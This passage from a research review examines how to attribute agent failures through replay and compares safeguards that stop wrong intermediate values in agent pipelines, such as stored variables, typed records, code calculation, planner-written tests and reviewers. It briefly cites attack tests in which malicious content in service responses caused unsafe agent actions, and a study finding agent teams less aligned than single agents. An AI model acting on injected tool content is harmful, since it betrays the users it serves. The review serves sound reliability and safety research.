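Pakhomov and Nijkamp (November 2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that researchers can't tell from a finished log whether something caused a failure or merely occurred alongside it. In their view, researchers who attribute a failure to something in an agent's history should restore the system to that point, change only that part of the history and let the agent continue. Researchers should also measure how faithfully the restored system reproduces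 the original.

An attack route can account for most unsafe actions simply because most tests use it, even if it is no more dangerous than other routes. In one collection of attack tests, 84.9% of the unsafe actions followed from malicious content in service responses, but 84.6% of the labelled tasks used that route. After adjustment, the data showed no clear difference between it and the alternative.

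In ChainSWE, a coding test that Pakhomov and Nijkamp discuss, agents had to fix several bugs in sequence. They solved 58.9% when the experimenters reset the code to a correct version before each bug, but 36.5% when they had to continue from their own earlier work. Comparing the two results measures the effect of inherited errors, which cannot be measured by labeling finished logs.

Their own experiment tested whether replays match the original run. They saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools fail at random, and restored each state five times. The five copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved data didn't include the original run's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the team saved that too, all 24 matched. Agreement among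 copies is therefore not enough to show that a replay is faithful.

The main practical objection is that exact replay is often impossible with commercial models. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a hosted model, none of four comparable replies matched, whereas 34 of 34 matched on a system they controlled. They accept that researchers can compare distributions instead, but this requires many replays. Distinguishing a 70% success rate from a 90% one takes about 60 replays of each version under the usual statistical standards. A run with ten suspected steps would therefore need roughly 600 corrected replays, plus the controls.

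It's also unclear how much replay fidelity affects the final answer. The experiment with random tool failures used no language model, and the final grade was the same in every comparison. Even a perfect replay doesn't determine what the correction should be. A repair message may contain a hint that helps the agent for an unrelated reason. And if the solver has already saved the 0.450 to a database, correcting only the conversation leaves the right value in the log and the wrong one in the database, a situation that could never have occurred.

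Pakhomov and Nijkamp would accept a method that takes fewer resources than replaying every failure, such as a model judge, if researchers had validated it on a representative set of replayed cases. For errors like the one in the revenue example, anyone with the log can do much of the checking with a calculator. Dividing 540 by 1,250 gives 0.432, and substituting that for 0.450 changes the verdict. A replay becomes necessary when a later step involves judgement, for example if a reviewer might have questioned growth of 12.5% but accepted 8.0%.

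## Which safeguards stop a wrong value before the final answer?

Finding the source of a wrong answer can take hundreds of replays, so it makes sense to stop a wrong value earlier. Developers can build the pipeline so that the solver never retypes or calculates a value, or they can check what the solver writes and make it try again if the check fails. In the revenue example, the solver wrote 0.450 instead of 0.432. It may have used the first year's headcount, made a mistake in the division or invented the figure, and many safeguards stop only one of these errors.

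### Passing values by name

ReWOO's numbered placeholders already pass values by reference. *MAVEN* (2026), which tests agents on long scientific problems, gives each tool result an identifier so later steps can look it up. *CaveAgent* (Ran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to whole tables and other objects by keeping results as variables in a Python session that stays open throughout the task. The language model writes code that refers to the variables by name, and a value enters the model's context only if the code prints it.

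In the revenue example, the system would store the database results as revenue_2 = 540 and staff_2 = 1250. The solver would then write revenue_2 / staff_2 instead of the numbers, so it could not mistype 1,250. It could still choose the wrong variable. If it wrote revenue_2 / staff_1, the result would be exactly 0.450, which is wrong even though both values came correctly from the database.

Ran and colleagues tested whether passing objects helps on 30 tasks with stock-market data. When they removed this feature but still let the model run code, success fell from 100% to 80% on data queries and from 90% to 40% on charts. It stayed at 100% on data analysis. If each group had ten tasks, the drops amount to two data queries and five charts. They attribute the data query failures to large datasets that filled the model's input, not to miscopied figures. The test therefore supports passing objects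 to handle large data, but it doesn't show how many copying errors this prevents.

Stored variables didn't eliminate mistakes either. In another test, four models read and changed up to 25 variables. Three made no errors, but Qwen3 Coder scored 80% in the tests with 15 and 20 variables. It scored 77.5% in conversations that required tracking household devices and 85% in those that required tracking a bank account. The paper doesn't report how many of these errors came from choosing the wrong variable. Its only demonstrations of passing objects between agents are worked examples.

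In *ContractBench*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could return a tool's output unchanged. The values, such as login tokens and temporary download links, fail if a single character changes or if the agent uses them too late. A program compared a digital fingerprint of each returned value with that of the original. The team ran 38 models three times on each of 33 tasks, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 77.8% of runs.

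Only five of the tasks test exact copying without also setting deadlines or limits on requests, so the figure does not measure copying accuracy. Still, the results suggest that a model update can make copying worse. GPT-5 succeeded in 70.7% of runs, while its successor GPT-5.1 succeeded in 48.5%. Most of the additional failures involved wrong, altered or missing values, not missed deadlines.

Sometimes the software around the model corrupts the value. For example, a tool interface that keeps only the first 200 characters of an input will break a 256-character link. Wang, He and colleagues propose storing the link and giving the model a short handle, such as "@HANDLE:url_1", which code replaces with the full link when the tool runs. They don't report testing this. Business figures are much shorter than links, so models probably miscopy them less often. A fingerprint check in the revenue example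 would catch a headcount mistyped as 1,205, but it would accept the correctly copied headcount, 1,200, if it only checked that the number came from the database.

### Records that include a source

A typed record stores a result in fixed fields instead of a sentence. The second year's headcount could have the fields "value: 1,250", "source: staff database", "year: 2" and "error: none". If the solver picked the first year's record by mistake, ordinary code could compare the record's year field with the year the calculation needs and stop the calculation.

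*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) describes Leni, a commercial system whose planner inspects each record before it continues. Each record contains a value, a citation, a confidence flag and an error class. The report is the maker's evaluation of its own product, though it discloses this and corrects an inflated score from an earlier company report.

A small language model fills in Leni's records from the raw tool output and could miscopy a value. The wrong value would then have a genuine citation, which might make it look more trustworthy than it would in a sentence. Code that copies the value directly from the database avoids this risk, but works only if the tool's output has a predictable format.

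Leni correctly answered 75.2% of 165 questions from GAIA, a test of general assistants, compared with an estimated 60% for its base model with minimal tools. The company attributes most of this gain to dividing the work between a planner and executors and choosing a suitable model for each step. It did not test the system without the typed records, so their contribution is unknown.

### Moving the calculation into code

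Storing the right inputs doesn't prevent a wrong division. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models derive their answers from the intermediate results they write down. One task was to grade a chemistry answer by marking six to eight statements true or false and then giving a total score. The team changed some of the marks and asked for the score again. Changing the mark on a two-point statement from false to true should have raised the score by two.

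The team tested 12 open models on four tasks: grading, fact-checking, checking statements against tables and predicting a program's output. They measured how often the answer matched the intermediate result before that result was changed, and how often it matched both before and after the change. Averaged over the models, the second rate was 7 percentage points lower than the first on the table task and 18 to 24 points lower on the other three.

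This is a problem for any safeguard that corrects an intermediate value and leaves the rest to the solver. If a gate replaced the 0.450 with 0.432, the solver might still write that the company met its target. The models also tended to follow changes that introduced an error more often than changes that corrected one. However, ignoring an intermediate result can also help. On the programming task, large Qwen models often seem to have worked out the answer from the program itself, which would protect them from a false intermediate value.

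Somov and colleagues then had eight of the models pass the intermediate result to a tool that calculated the final answer. The gap between the two figures fell below 3 points in most cases. The main exceptions were two small models on the grading task, Gemma-2 2B (26 points) and Falcon-3 3B (18 points), which apparently struggled to write the tool call.

The improvement is convincing, but its size is uncertain. The paper reports Qwen-3 8B's fact-checking gap without the tool as 63 points in this comparison but 41 in the main results, and doesn't explain the difference. A small gap also doesn't prove that a model uses its intermediate results well. Llama-3.2 3B had no gap on the table task even without the tool, because its answers never matched its intermediate results.

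Stronger instructions were much less reliable than the tool. When Qwen-3 8B was told to treat the intermediate result as the ultimate truth, the share of answers that matched before and after the change rose from 52% to 63% on grading but fell from 31% to 21% on fact-checking. But short instructions that named the trusted file or required a status declaration worked well in the experiments on tool results.

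In the revenue example, the pipeline could use code to calculate both ratios and the growth rate, and to compare that rate with 10%. If the inputs are right, the code returns 8.0% and "missed". But it will return 12.5% and "met" if the solver passes it an invented 0.450 or the first year's headcount. The extra calls can also reduce accuracy, as they did for the three models that solved school problems better in prose than with a calculator.

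### A test for every subtask

Checking the solver's output can catch errors that stored variables and code let through. The gates in Singh and Pawar's financial pipeline compared numbers with reference values, but most tasks don't come with those. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, therefore have the planner write the tests. Their system, VERIMAP, works as follows:

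1. The planner divides the task into subtasks, names every input and output, and writes tests for each subtask. Some tests are Python code and others are instructions in plain language.
2. The solver, which can be a cheaper model with tools, receives one subtask and its named inputs but not the original task.
3. A verifier runs the Python tests and asks a language model to judge the plain-language ones. The output has to pass them all.
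4. After a failure, the solver receives the error message or explanation and tries again, with a limit of three attempts.
5. If the output still fails, the planner receives a record of what happened and writes a new plan. The work restarts from the beginning, and the system stops after five rounds.

The planner doesn't see the benchmark's answers, so the tests are only as good as its understanding of the task. For the second year's revenue per head, it might write any of these:

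| Test | Solver writes 0.450 | Solver writes 0.432 |
|---|---|---|
| The figure is a positive number | Passes | Passes |
| Figure × second year's staff = 540 | 562.5, fails | 540, passes |
| Figure × first year's staff = 540 | 540, passes | 518.4, fails |

The last test is worse than having no test, because it contains the same mistake as the solver and therefore approves the wrong value and sends the right one back for correction.

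Xu, Zhang and colleagues give an example from a mathematics competition in which a test catches a wrong value. The problem is to find the value of x that never solves (1 + a)x⁴ + x³ − (3a + 2)x² − 4a = 0, whatever the value of a. The solver answered 2 and −2, and the tests for that step accepted both. A Python test at the next step put each number back into the equation. The left side is always 16 for x = 2, but it is always 0 for x = −2, so −2 is a solution for every a. The test rejected −2, and the solver got the right answer on the next attempt.

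The team compared VERIMAP with three alternatives: the planner's model doing the whole task with tools, a plan without checks, and a plan with a general reviewer that checks each result against the instructions. Every version with a plan used GPT-4o-mini as the solver.

| Task and planner's model | Planner's model alone | Plan without checks | Plan with general reviewer | VERIMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
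| Olympiads (competition maths), o3 | 58.6% | 47.8% | 56.9% | 68.4% |
| Olympiads, GPT-4.1 | 40.8% | 21.4% | 29.0% | 41.2% |
| GSM8K (school maths), GPT-4.1 | 91.8% | 57.2% | 87.0% | 93.6% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (programming), GPT-4.1 | 36.5% | 28.4% | 28.4% | 40.5% |
| MultiHopRAG (search), GPT-4.1 | 68.4% | 67.0% | 77.6% | 78.2% |
| MultiHopRAG, o3 | 31.8% | 52.0% | 65.8% | 55.8% |
| MultiHopRAG, Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.4% | 74.2% | 79.0% | 64.6% |

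VERIMAP's 9.8-point gain on Olympiads is measured against o3 working alone. With GPT-4.1 as the planner, the gain on the same 500 problems was only 0.4 points, or two problems. VERIMAP depends heavily on a good planner, but even a strong one isn't always enough. On the search questions, Claude Sonnet 4 scored almost 20 points higher alone than as VERIMAP's planner.

Much of the benefit came from replanning. With GPT-4.1 and only one plan, VERIMAP scored 32.0% on Olympiads, compared with 41.2% with replanning. But the comparison with the general reviewer doesn't isolate the effect of the tests, because VERIMAP also passes named values in a fixed format, while the reviewer's version passes text.

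### What passes the tests

VERIMAP's final answer passed the tests but was wrong on what appears to be 55.4% of all Olympiads problems. In total, 58.8% of its final answers were wrong, so about 94% of the wrong answers had passed. A user therefore learns very little from a pass about whether the answer is right. The tests could still have caught more than 6% of all errors, because the pipeline stops as soon as an output passes, and the errors it repaired before then don't appear in the final answers.

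The tests also rejected right answers in 21.6% of the BigCodeBench-Hard tasks and 18.6% of those in HumanEval, another programming benchmark. On both maths collections, they did so in at most 1% of cases. Wrongly rejecting an answer requires at least one more attempt and can lead the solver to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

VERIMAP's main advantage over a general reviewer seems to come from its executable tests. On BigCodeBench-Hard, where it ran an average of 14 Python tests per task, wrong answers passed in 23.0% of tasks, compared with 71.6% for the reviewer. On MultiHopRAG, where nearly all its tests were in plain language, VERIMAP did slightly worse than the reviewer, at 21.2% compared with 18.8%. Executable tests are well suited to checking revenue per head, but not an explanation of why revenue rose.

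### Running the work again

Leni uses a different check for spreadsheets. The model that edits a workbook can write a formula without seeing the result, so the system recalculates the file in LibreOffice and reads the values. A small model trained for this purpose compares the values with the task. If it flags a problem, the main model tries to correct it.

The check ran on 397 benchmark tasks, and 40 of the workbooks contained errors. It flagged 8 of the 40, and the main model repaired 6 of those 8. The check raised no false alarms on the 357 correct workbooks. The whole system scored 91.25%, 11 points above its base model, but the check accounts for only 1.5 of those points.

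Recalculation catches a formula that produces an unexpected value, but it can't show that the formula is correct. If the solver's formula divides the second year's revenue by the first year's staff, LibreOffice will return 0.450 every time, and the comparing model has to detect the wrong cell reference. Dastidar hasn't yet established why the check missed the other 32 errors.

A check involves the same trade-off as an instruction to distrust tools, and the report gives a formula for it. Let p be the share of steps that are right before the check. The check flags a share c of the wrong steps, and the pipeline repairs a share r of those. It also flags a share f of the right steps by mistake, and a needless correction spoils a share b of those. Checking therefore helps only if

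(1 − p) × c × r > p × f × b.

For the spreadsheets, the gain from the check is 0.101 × 0.20 × 0.75, or about 1.5 percentage points. The check raised no false alarms in 357 cases, but the true rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, the loss would be 0.9 points even if every false alarm spoiled a right answer, so the check would still be worthwhile. As solvers improve, however, even rare false alarms can do more harm than a weak check prevents. If the model were already right 99% of the time, the same check would gain 0.15 points and could lose 0.99.

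### Finding the cause and making a new plan

After a check fails, the agent still has to work out what went wrong. *ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) presents 10,626 cases in which an agent receives a partly completed plan with errors. Some steps run in parallel, so one mistake can affect several branches. The 14 types of error include missing dependencies between steps, wrong arguments, timeouts and needless tool calls. The agent must write a diagnosis and a revised plan, which another language model scores from 0 to 100.

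| Model and type of case | Diagnosis | Structure of new plan | Quality of recovery | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, error in the latest round | 78.9 | 73.6 | 55.2 | 94.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, errors over several rounds | 76.4 | 70.4 | 53.8 | 94.1% |
| GPT-5.2, error in the latest round | 81.8 | 57.5 | 41.2 | 92.6% |
| GPT-4o mini, error in the latest round | 46.2 | 49.9 | 29.8 | 89.3% |

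Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average in both kinds of case. Most models diagnosed errors better than they recovered from them, but they still completed most of the tasks. The recovery score also penalises unnecessary changes and extra rounds, so low scores mostly reflect inefficient repairs rather than failed ones.

Errors that don't trigger a message were harder to diagnose. DeepSeek-V4-flash scored 69.3 on needless tool calls and 84.3 on wrong arguments. If the solver in the revenue example passed the wrong headcount to a calculator, that would be a wrong argument, one of the easier types. If it misread a correct result and wrote 0.450 itself, the error would fall outside the 14 types, so Guan and colleagues' results don't show how well agents recover from it. Their study also used simulated tools.

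Training can improve recovery a little. Guan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to prefer higher-scoring recoveries, and its average score on errors in the latest round rose from 43.9 to 49.1. Its completion rate, which doesn't depend on the scoring model, rose from 91.8% to 94.3%.

Naming only the type of error may not help much. Wang, He and colleagues let GPT-5.1 retry 42 tasks it had failed. It succeeded on 6 without a hint, 8 when they named the right type of error and 5 when they named a wrong one. These differences could be due to chance. VERIMAP's error messages are more specific because they can show which number failed which test, but no experiment compares the two kinds of feedback.

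### Why another reviewer may not help

The general reviewer in Xu, Zhang and colleagues' experiment had the same tools as the solver and ran on the same model. It raised accuracy on school maths from 57.2% to 87.0% but made no difference to accuracy on BigCodeBench-Hard. There, the pipeline produced wrong programs for 53 of the 74 tasks, and the reviewer approved all 53.

A model may overlook its own errors because it repeats the reasoning that led to them. When the company behind Leni replaced its specially trained comparison model with the model that had edited the spreadsheets, the number of repaired workbooks fell from six to two. This is weak evidence because the counts are small and come from a single run. The drop could also be due to the editing model's lack of special training, rather than to its having written the work. The company didn't test a strong general model that had not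 written the workbook, which would help separate these explanations.

*AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 12 tasks, teams of agents achieved business goals better than single agents but were less aligned. This result is about alignment rather than arithmetic, so it doesn't show that teams let more wrong values through.

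In the revenue pipeline, a reviewer would probably be most useful if asked specifically to fetch both figures from the database again and redo the division. A general request to review the report could easily lead to another approval, especially if the reviewer sees only the finished text.

### Matching the safeguard to the error

The table applies each safeguard on its own to the three ways in which the solver could have arrived at 0.450.

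| Safeguard | Uses the first year's staff | Divides wrongly | Invents the figure | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored variables | Stops mistyping, but not a wrong choice | Misses it | Misses it | Storage that all steps can use |
| Typed records | Stops it if code compares the years | Misses it | Stops it if code requires a valid source | Accurate fields |
| Division in code | Misses it | Stops it | Stops it only if the solver has to use the result | A calculator and the right formula |
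| Planner's multiplication test | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | A correct test and the original figures |
| Spreadsheet recalculation | May miss it | Stops it | May miss it | A tool that can run again |
| Comparison with a known answer | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | A reference value |
| General reviewer | May stop it | May stop it | May stop it | The original figures and a reason to recalculate |

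Stored variables and code don't judge whether a value is right, so they can't raise false alarms about it. They take effort mainly in development, and they can reduce the text a model has to read. With DeepSeek-V3.2, CaveAgent used 28% fewer tokens than ordinary tool calls on one set of tasks. Tests and reviewers need extra model calls for every retry. Xu, Zhang and colleagues put VERIMAP's additional cost at around a tenth of a cent per task, with a cheap model as the solver. Leni estimates that its small checking model costs about a tenth as much per call as a leading model.

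The safeguards also work well together. If code stores both inputs and does the division, and later steps use only the stored result, an invented 0.450 can't enter the calculation. The planner's multiplication test would then catch the wrong choice of headcount. These safeguards wouldn't help if the plan had left staff out. The code would correctly calculate revenue growth of 12.5%, and the result would pass a test based on the same plan. To catch that error, a check has to compare the plan with the user's question.
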